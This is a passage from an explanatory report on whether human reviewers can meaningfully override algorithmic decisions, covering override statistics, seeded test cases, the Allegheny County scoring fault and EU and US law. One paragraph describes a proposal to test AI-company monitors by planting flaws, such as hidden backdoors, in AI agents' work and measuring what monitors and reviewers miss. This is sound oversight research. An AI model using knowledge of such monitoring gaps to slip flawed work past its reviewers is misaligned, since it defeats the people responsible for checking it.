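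An average override rate can also hide who gets a real review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers using software to score job applicants often claimed that hiring managers made the decisions, but the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' scores or answers. Suppose a manager carefully reads 20 applications that the software rated green and rejects 5 of them, then rejects 80 rated red unread. Her overall override rate is 5%, but it is 25% for the green applicants and zero for the red ones, who most needed someone to catch a mistake.

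### Why a high rate can mislead too

An employer worried about a low override rate might require staff to reject at least one recommendation in ten. Staff could meet the quota by rejecting recommendations at random, or by making changes too small to matter, such as moving an appointment by a day. The table compares two offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations, 80 of them wrong.

| | Staff override after reading the file | Staff override at random |
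|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 60 | 8 on average |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 40 | 92 on average |
| Mistakes remaining | 60 | 164 on average |

Without any overrides, there would be 80 mistakes, so the random overrides double the total. Even sincere overrides often lower accuracy, as the studies of recruiters and bail judges found. A disengagement rate can likewise rise because a company's test drivers have become more careful.

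*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about corrections in general and recommends combining the figures with detailed reviews of individual cases. It also recommends that organizations check the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews and whether reviewers have the authority to decide freely.

### Recording a judgment before the recommendation

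An employer can measure private disagreement more directly by asking staff to decide before they see the algorithm's output. If a worker's first judgment differs from the recommendation in 20 cases out of 100 and her final decision differs in 2, she has changed her decision to match the recommendation in 18.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, observed this process in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers met to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to discuss and assess the report before opening the score, then consider the score in their final decision.

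The researchers had transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, including those that teams assessed without the score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered the ambiguous evidence after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert the colleagues who were already handling another report about the child.

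When a score surprised them, the caseworkers usually explained it away. They said the software gave too much weight to a family's history or didn't account for recent events, such as a divorce. They found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number." In a statistical test, the scores had no significant link to the teams' decisions.

This is good evidence that the score had little influence on these teams, but it doesn't show that they were right to ignore it. They had learned in training that the score didn't require any particular action, so they faced less pressure than workers who need approval to reject a score. Even so, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision not to investigate "because of the score." The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful or more eager to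 show independence.

When a worker switches to the algorithm's recommendation, the reason can also be hard to interpret. She may have learned something from it, she may trust it too much, or she may be afraid to disagree. Comparing her first and final judgments with the outcome would show whether switching helped. To find out whether she still disagreed, the employer would have to ask her in a way her manager couldn't trace to her.

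Recording first judgments takes time, because the worker has to assess the whole case without help. The Douglas County teams spent an average of about 12 minutes per report, so a team could assess about 40 in an eight-hour day. An employer could reduce the burden by asking for first judgments in only a random sample of cases. The European Union document suggests the method only for non-urgent tasks.

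If managers can see the answers workers enter before seeing the recommendation, a worker who doesn't want to appear to disagree with the software could guess what it will recommend and enter that instead of their own judgment. In Douglas County, caseworkers sometimes guessed the score aloud before opening it, although they did so out of curiosity.

### Seeded test cases

A *seeded test case* contains a recommendation known to be wrong, and an employer places it among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches the error. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit tests of reviewers' power to intervene, to remedy "fictional human oversight," its term for oversight in which reviewers lack the practical capacity to judge independently.

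Suppose an employer plants 200 wrong recommendations and its reviewers reject 150 of them. The catch rate is 75%. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, is approximately

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200),

or 69% to 81%. If the employer had used only 20 cases and the reviewers had caught 15, the same formula would give a range of about 56% to 94%. The calculation treats the 200 results as independent. If ten reviewers judged 20 cases each and some were much better than others, the true uncertainty would be larger.

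The catch rate also allows a rough estimate of how many real mistakes reviewers miss. If they caught 75% of the planted mistakes and 30 real ones during the test, there were about 40 real mistakes and they missed 10. This estimate works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Employers should plant correct recommendations as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake. They also need to know why reviewers accepted the other 50. A nurse who spots a mistake but is afraid to override it gets the same result as one who never noticed it. Confidential interviews soon after the test could help distinguish the two.

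*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a version of this test for AI systems that need human approval to act. Reviewers would receive proposals with important errors, and the software would block any they approved before harm occurred. The employer would still have to pay for realistic cases and for reviewers' time, which would come to 40 hours for 200 cases at 12 minutes each.

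An employer can improve its reviewers' test results by planting obvious mistakes, testing only its best reviewers or giving them extra time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer examined drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught 32% of the mistakes when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. A human reviewer who catches 75% of planted mistakes on a quiet afternoon may likewise catch far fewer under her normal quota.

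People who know they are being tested may behave differently. They may read more carefully because a missed mistake would count against them, and they may be more suspicious of every recommendation because they expect more mistakes than usual. A reviewer who normally fears overriding the software may feel safe doing so in a test because she knows her employer wants her to catch the mistake. These effects would all make reviewers look better than they are on an ordinary day. But a reviewer who realizes that a case is fake may not bother with it, which would make her look worse.

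Unannounced tests reduce the problem but may make staff feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Another approach is to tell staff that testing is continuous without telling them which cases are tests. In X-ray security screening, Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. According to the European Union document, this keeps screeners alert when real threats are so rare that attention tends to fade.

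The tests then become part of the job and change the performance they measure. If one real bag in 1,000 contains a threat and the software adds 20 fictional ones, 20 of the 21 threats are fake. The catch rate is measured on screeners who see a threat about every 50 bags, and they would probably be less attentive if the employer turned the fictional threats off. They might also learn to recognize the fake images, and then a high catch rate would be weak evidence that they catch real threats.

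The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Published results are scarce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which discusses how leading AI companies check the work of their own AI agents, states that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what automated monitors flag. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and measuring how many the monitors and reviewers together fail to catch. If the monitors flag 80% of the flaws and reviewers catch 75% of those, the company catches 60% overall. A test that gave every flaw directly to the reviewers would not count the flaws that the monitors failed to flag.

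### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks. A software fault at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline let researchers study real decisions. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

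De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They excluded reports that legally required an investigation or concerned a family already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports from the period up to December 2017. If workers had followed the scores blindly, they would have treated correct and incorrect scores alike.

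| Score shown to the worker | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High enough to make investigation "mandatory" | 66% |
| The same, but the corrected score was below the mandatory level | 57% |
| 11 to 15, but the corrected score was higher | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, other cases | about 30% |

Workers seem to have noticed many of the scores that were too low. For reports whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate stayed about the same no matter how low the displayed score was. The county also decided to provide services to more than half of the families it investigated in the third group, compared with 15% in the fourth, so many of the extra investigations were probably justified.

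The workers could still open the county's records, which often contained the information that the software had replaced with a zero. They also had experience screening calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped, and they ask whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

Workers and supervisors declined 34% of the "mandatory" investigations, even though declining required extra approval. Even a rate that high doesn't show how many more they would have declined if they had felt free to.

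The fault affected some kinds of cases more than others, so the reports with wrong scores may have differed from other reports in more than their scores. In a second paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) controlled for the corrected score, the type of allegation, the month and the worker in a regression. Reports whose scores were too low still had about 70% higher odds of investigation than correctly scored reports. If workers had simply ignored the errors, the odds should have been about equal. The affected families may have been at greater risk than their corrected scores suggested, and workers may have been responding to that risk without realizing that the score was wrong.

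The second paper also found a slight tendency to follow wrong "mandatory" flags. With other factors held equal, an incorrect flag roughly doubled the odds of investigation, although the estimate is imprecise and could just about be due to chance. Workers could have discounted wrong flags and still followed them too often. For example, if they would have investigated 40% of these families without a flag, doubling the odds would raise the share to 57%, still below the 66% for all flagged reports.

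Fogliato and colleagues describe this tendency as automation bias, but it appeared where workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. A worker who recognized that the flag was wrong but didn't want to ask her supervisor would have made the same decision as one who believed it, so the data can't show whether workers trusted the flag or were reluctant to seek approval.

People may also resist errors in only one direction. Both papers cite a study by Bushway and others (2012) of mistakes people in Maryland made when calculating recommended sentences. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offense was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

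Natural faults are easy to study if the organization has kept both the displayed score and the data needed to correct it. Nobody has to put a child at risk by planting a false score, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say would be unethical. But nobody can plan when a natural fault will occur, and an organization can hide one that would embarrass it. The researchers praise Allegheny County for disclosing this one, since organizations rarely disclose technical faults even though they are common.

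### Outcomes and appeals

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the most relevant evidence is what happened after both accepted and overridden recommendations.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions with an override rate of 2%. Of the 200 overrides, 30 are wrong, and of the 9,800 acceptances, 490 are wrong. Checking every override would reveal 30 of the 520 mistakes. A random sample of 400 acceptances would contain about 20 mistakes, so the agency could estimate that about 490 of all the acceptances were wrong.

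Following up cases can take years, and some outcomes are never observed, so independent experts can instead decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the recommendation or the worker's decision. An agency can make its results look better by choosing a convenient outcome, such as counting every case without a complaint as a success. The European Union document also warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and leaves mistakes in unsampled cases uncorrected. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

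Appeal reversals are easier to gather as evidence because the agency already has the records. Their main limitation is that most people don't appeal, as was the case with naviHealth's denials. They may not know how to, or may fear that appealing will harm them, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes. Appeals also miss mistakes in people's favor, since few applicants appeal when they receive a benefit they shouldn't have.

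An agency could reduce its number of reversals by making the appeal form longer. It could also let the original reviewer handle the appeal, because people are often reluctant to admit their own mistakes. Fewer reversals are good news only if appeals remain easy to file and someone other than the original reviewer decides them.

### Review times and differences between reviewers

Review times can show that a careful check was impossible, as with Cigna's batches of denials, but they are less useful for showing that one took place. In Douglas County, teams spent between 1 and 40 minutes on a report. The shortest discussions usually concerned families with no history and allegations that clearly didn't call for an investigation, so a quick decision was often reasonable.

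Comparing the time reviewers spend on easy and hard cases is more informative than the override rate. If a reviewer takes eight seconds over both a simple address change and a 60-page medical file, she is probably not reading the file. These data take little effort to collect, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An employer can also make everyone wait a minute before approving, which raises the average time without making anyone read.

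Comparing reviewers can show differences that an average hides. If an office assigns 500 similar cases to each of four reviewers and they override 1%, 2%, 2% and 15% of them, the 15% is very unlikely to be due to chance. That reviewer may be careless, unusually skilled or less afraid of her manager. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) studied such differences among child-abuse hotline workers by looking at how closely each worker's decisions matched the risk scores.

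The comparison is fair only if the reviewers get similar cases. A specialist who handles the most complicated files should have a different rate. Similar rates don't prove good oversight either, because all four reviewers may be under the same pressure. If managers publish the figures, the comparison may itself pressure reviewers to move toward the average to avoid attention.

### Removing a pressure to see whether overrides rise

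An employer can test for suppressed disagreement by removing a burden from some reviewers and watching their override rate. Suppose it stops requiring supervisor approval for overrides in randomly chosen teams, and their override rate rises from 2% to 12% while other teams stay at 2%. If staff disagree with the algorithm as often as before, the approval rule was preventing five of every six overrides they would otherwise have made. The employer would still have to check whether the additional overrides were right.

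This test takes little effort if the employer already records overrides, but any extra overrides may lead to more mistakes while it runs. An employer can also skew the result toward no effect by officially dropping a target while supervisors keep asking about it, or toward a large effect by hinting that it now expects more overrides. Comparisons over time without a control group are weaker evidence, but they can still be informative when the pressure comes and goes, as it does for judges who face elections.

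Removing each pressure separately can help distinguish the explanations for a 2% override rate. The table shows the expected effect on three of the reviewers described earlier, and on one who is both hurried and afraid. She reads one file in ten, disagrees with the algorithm on 20% of those, and overrides it in one in ten of those disagreements, so her rate starts at 0.2%.

| Reviewer | Current override rate | After removing penalties and approvals | After giving enough time to read every file | After both changes |
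|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to disagree | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Under pressure | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Reads few files | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Hurried and afraid | 0.2% | 2% | 2% | 20% |

The figures are based on the assumptions that reviewers use all the extra time and freedom and that the files they currently skip are like the ones they read. For the hurried and frightened reviewer, a lower quota or a no-penalty rule alone raises the override rate by only 1.8 percentage points, while both together raise it by almost 20. An employer that tested only one of them could conclude that its staff mostly agreed with the algorithm, even though they would reject one recommendation in five if both were in place.

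## Rules and workplace arrangements that protect the power to override

An employer that discovers its penalties are suppressing overrides can keep those penalties unless a law prohibits them. Most laws on human review require a person to check an algorithm's decisions before they take effect, but few limit how the organization may penalize that person for disagreeing.

### The GDPR and token reviewers

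Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. According to Barot, the right doesn't apply if the person has consented, a contract makes the automation necessary or a law provides for it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

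On a literal reading, an organization can avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on the output. Green argues that this encourages superficial review. He also objects that the right to ask for a human puts the burden on people the decision has already hurt, many of whom don't know they can ask.

Regulators have insisted that human involvement be "meaningful". The UK's ICO wrote in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 of the GDPR just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made meaningful human involvement the legal test. Green found that such policies broadly agree that a reviewer needs the power to disagree, an understanding of the system, and the ability to weigh all the relevant information for herself. None defines how much of this is enough.

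In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gave banks a score predicting whether a customer would repay. A bank employee formally made the lending decision, but according to Barot, employees systematically relied on the score. The ruling applies whether employees trust the score, have no time to check it or are afraid of their managers, because the bank depends on the score in all three cases. However, it does not protect employees who start to disagree with the score.

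The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case against Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud and said its staff had reviewed their cases. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. The ruling helped the drivers, but the case was not about how Uber treated its reviewers.

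Rulings like these give employers a reason to make human review look independent. An employer can do that by giving reviewers more time and freedom, or by telling them to reject a few recommendations each week. The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Authority and support under the AI Act

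The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's job in more detail. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. *Better Together?* notes that these overseers are expected to understand and respond to anomalies. Providers must also enable them to be aware of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). That awareness might help a radiologist who trusts a mistaken mammogram rating, but it probably would not have helped Melissa Beebe, who already doubted the sepsis alert when she drew her patient's blood.

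Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm DLA Piper argues that this wording directs attention to the deployer's working conditions as well as the provider's design. Before they start using the system, some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that describes how human oversight and complaints will work.

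A regulator could use Article 26 against some forms of pressure by arguing that a nurse who needs a physician's permission for every override lacks authority, or that a caseworker with 90 seconds per file lacks support. But the article doesn't expressly forbid employers from disciplining reviewers for overrides or setting them deviation targets. Poland's job-center advisers also had formal authority. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, concludes more generally that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on overseers' place in an organization's governance.

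Nobody can enforce these duties yet, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed their start date of August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products. Medical devices are in the second group, as the National Law Review notes, so a hospital whose alert software counts as a medical device has almost two more years before the duties apply.

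### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires digital labor platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, to employ enough people to oversee the decisions that their automated systems make or support. These reviewers must have the authority to override the systems and protection from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for exercising these functions.

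In the threshold formula, this rule limits both Lo, the penalty for a wrong override, and the part of c that comes from penalties for overriding at all. A smaller bonus for a reviewer who restores too many drivers' accounts could count as adverse treatment, although courts will have to decide what the phrase covers. The requirement to employ enough people also affects quotas, since a platform with three reviewers and 10,000 decisions a day would struggle to show that the reviewers can oversee them all.

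However, the protection covers only people whom the platform has put in charge of "oversight and evaluation." A separate paragraph requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but it doesn't repeat the protection for that human. Article 11 gives drivers and couriers a contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority to explain decisions, but it doesn't mention protection from discipline either. A platform could therefore divide the work so that the employee who confirms deactivations is not formally an overseer and falls outside the protection.

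Proving retaliation may also be harder for a reviewer than for a courier. If a courier loses her account after exercising her rights under the directive and can show facts that suggest a connection, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. That article applies to people who perform platform work, so a reviewer whom the platform fires after she restores 30 accounts may have to prove the connection herself, unless national law protects her better.

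A courier who refuses an assignment has even less protection. Article 12 of the directive forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers, and a harsh minimum acceptance rate could count as such pressure. But the article covers only workers with an employment relationship, and many couriers are officially self-employed. The directive makes it easier for them to claim employee status, but some may have to win that claim before Article 12 protects them.

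National data protection authorities will enforce Article 10 on data protection matters, with fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Each country must first write the directive into its own law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that all but four member states missed the December 2, 2026 deadline. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

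Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting an earlier directive on whistleblowers.

Even after every country complies, the directive will cover only platforms. Warehouse supervisors, hospital nurses and benefits office clerks will have to rely on other laws.

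### Physician review in Medicare and California

American rules on health insurance mostly concern who decides and on what grounds. Since 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including medical history and doctors' recommendations. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance saying that an insurer may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but can't end care based on the prediction alone. The software in this example closely resembles nH Predict.

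UnitedHealth says physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, which would be consistent with these rules. The rules don't address the length-of-stay targets of the coordinators who choose which cases the physicians review. Patients also have trouble enforcing insurers' obligations in court, because the Medicare Act overrode most of the claims in *Lokken*.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide, after considering the patient's clinical history and the treating provider's recommendation. Signing a batch of such denials without opening the files would break that rule. But a doctor who spends only four minutes on a file because of a productivity dashboard may comply with the law even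 if she needed fifteen to find the mistake, and the act doesn't protect her job if she takes the time she needs.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green doubts that better drafting would solve the problem. Besides the 20 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, he found 14 that emphasize human discretion and 7 that call for meaningful human involvement. All of them depend on people recognizing bad outputs, and he argues that most research shows people do this poorly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but usually to detain people whose scores favored release, and they do so more often when the defendant is Black.

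Green also thinks that oversight rules can do harm, because they make a flawed tool seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it must not do so. The court could have examined whether the tool was good enough instead of relying on judges to correct it.

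Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it. The people disciplined in this case had accepted a wrong output, whereas Beebe feared punishment for rejecting one.

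The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) cites Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a worker who absorbs the blame and so protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver. The worker may still be partly at fault. In Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the test driver had been watching a television show on her phone, but US accident investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to ensure that she was paying attention.

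Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, which puts the burden on the agency to justify a tool before adopting it. In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm should be part of the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in tests.

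| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to decide together, it must show that the combination works. Green proposes laboratory experiments, first with lay people and then with the professionals who will use the tool, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. In the proposal's second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

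This process would probably have stopped Poland's profiling system, which failed basic methodological standards. It would also have made the ministry accountable for the system, instead of leaving advisers to correct its errors one person at a time.

One serious objection to Green's argument is that much of his evidence doesn't show whether people missed an error or saw it but didn't feel free to act. Pressure isn't the whole explanation, because participants in laboratory experiments also override badly, and they have no employer to fear. But as Green acknowledges, Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many faulty scores. They could check the underlying records, so the conditions of the work seem to matter a great deal.

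The EDPS is less pessimistic than Green, though it draws on similar evidence. It treats human oversight as one of several complementary safeguards and takes four conditions for it from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. Green doesn't propose removing people either, and says only that an agency should have evidence before it relies on them.

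A more practical objection is that institutional review could also become a formality. An agency could test its software on volunteers who have 20 minutes per case, publish the good results, and then give its staff a quota of 60 cases a day. The results would then be little evidence of how staff use the software at work. Green's monitoring stage would detect the problem only if it covered workloads and penalties as well as overrides. Public approval is also slow, and Green limits it to high-stakes government uses, so it would not apply to a private insurer like UnitedHealth.

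### Equal reasons and enough time

Employers can reduce the pressure on reviewers without waiting for a law. The simplest change is to ask for reasons for acceptances as well as overrides. Suppose explaining an acceptance adds a burden d, just as an override adds c. The worker then does better by overriding if

p > (Lo + c − d) / (Lo + La).

If c and d are equal, they cancel out. With penalties of 10 for either error and a burden of 2 for overrides alone, she has to be more than 60% sure that the algorithm is wrong before she overrides it. If acceptances carry the same burden, that threshold falls to 50%. Equal paperwork helps less when the penalties are unequal. With Lo at 10, La at 2 and c at 1, raising d from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold only from 92% to 83%.

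Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform that closes a courier's account must give her a written statement of reasons, even if a reviewer merely confirmed the software's recommendation. No statement is required if the reviewer overrides the recommendation and keeps the account open. This difference makes sense if losing an account does more harm than wrongly keeping one. But the platform could fill in the statement automatically, and then the requirement would add no effort to confirming a closure.

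Employers may object that writing reasons for acceptances takes too long. At two minutes each, 1,000 acceptances would take 33 hours, and reviewers would often write only that they agreed. Requiring reasons for a small sample of decisions keeps most of the benefit and takes a fraction of the time. There is no direct evidence here that requiring reasons equally for acceptances and overrides improves decisions. Agencies' current practice of requiring them only for overrides isn't well tested either, since Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

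Requiring the same paperwork for accepting and overriding a recommendation does little to help a worker who has no time to read the file. An employer can set the quota so that workers have time for a realistic number of overrides. The table uses the earlier example of an office where accepting a recommendation takes 6 minutes and overriding it takes 20.

| Overrides the quota allows for | Average minutes per case | Cases per 480-minute shift | Extra staff time for the same number of cases |
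|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 80 | None |
| 5% | 6.7 | 71 | 12% |
| 10% | 7.4 | 64 | 23% |
| 20% | 8.8 | 54 | 47% |

An override takes 14 minutes longer than an acceptance, which costs $14 if a reviewer earns $60 an hour. An employer will object to paying for a quarter more staff time, but the allowance pays for itself if an override prevents more than $14 of harm on average. Overrides that make decisions worse, as many of the recruiters' exceptions might have, would fail this test. The employer would also need to allow time for careful checks that end in agreement. It could choose a starting figure by having reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the recommendation.

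Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without such an allowance. From 2016 to 2019, software compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Government staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices and could in theory override the system. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without a proper review, influenced by policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. It's unclear from one scheme how much a lower target would have helped, and the experiments on time pressure used countdowns and puzzles, not real quotas.

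### Targets, discipline and reporting

Removing individual deviation targets costs little directly, but it takes away a management tool. An employer may say it needs to know which workers deviate from the algorithm most, and there is some support for this, since the recruiters who made more exceptions made worse hires. The employer can still track deviations across the whole organization to look for problems. To assess one worker, it should have someone check whether a sample of her decisions was right, including those where she followed the algorithm. That costs more than reading a percentage from a dashboard, but the percentage is of little use if chance alone can push a worker past her target, as it could with naviHealth's 1% limit.

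Some pressure will remain after the target is removed, because employees can work out what their manager wants without one. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

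The European Data Protection Supervisor argues that operators can act freely only if they don't fear "implicit or explicit consequences" for an override. This guidance is not legally binding, but an employer could adopt it by promising not to punish any honest override, even one that turns out badly.

Such a promise should bring the penalties for the two kinds of mistake closer together without removing the worker's stake in the outcome. If Lo and La are both 2 and an override adds a burden of 1, the threshold is 75%. If both penalties fall to 1, the threshold rises to 100%, and she never overrides because avoiding a mistake is not worth the effort of filling in the form. Real reviewers usually care about the patient or client, which keeps La above zero even without discipline. Still, an employer that promises amnesty for overrides should also make them quick to record.

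A careless worker might use the promise of protection to avoid discipline. The employer can exclude overrides based on false information or made without opening the file, and judge the rest by what the worker knew at the time. That standard may make it harder to dismiss someone whose judgment is consistently poor, which is a real drawback in a hospital or a child-protection agency. The employer would have fairer grounds for acting if it also applied the standard to cases where the worker accepted the algorithm's decision.

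Protected reporting deals with faults that affect many cases. A reviewer who notices that the software always ignores recent surgery should be able to tell someone other than the manager responsible for her quota. European whistleblower law will protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a tool can be wrong about surgery without breaking any law. An internal channel can cover such faults. The employer has to pay someone to investigate the reports, some of which will be mistaken. The employer also has to answer them, or staff will stop reporting, as some did at the Allegheny hotline.

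### Feedback on how overrides turn out

Workers can't improve their overrides if they never learn what happened afterward, which Debby Day said was the case at Cigna. The EDPS recommends teaching operators about cases where the system failed, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

Feedback can also make decisions worse, as algorithm aversion and the less skilled bail judges' reaction to a single violent arrest suggest. A worker should therefore see the results of many decisions together, both acceptances and overrides, because she will learn to stop overriding if she hears only about the overrides that ended badly.

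Individual results are also unreliable. Suppose a reviewer makes 20 overrides in a year and 12 prove right. Her success rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 81%. For a team with 400 overrides and the same success rate, the interval is 55% to 65%, which is precise enough to judge whether the team's overrides help overall, or with one kind of case and not another. An employer that bases a reviewer's bonus on her individual rate would be judging her largely on luck and giving her a new reason to avoid difficult overrides.

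Following up on outcomes takes staff time, and some outcomes never become known. An employer may also worry about creating records that a court could order it to hand over, as happened to UnitedHealth. The same records could help it defend a strict rule if they showed that staff overrides usually did harm.
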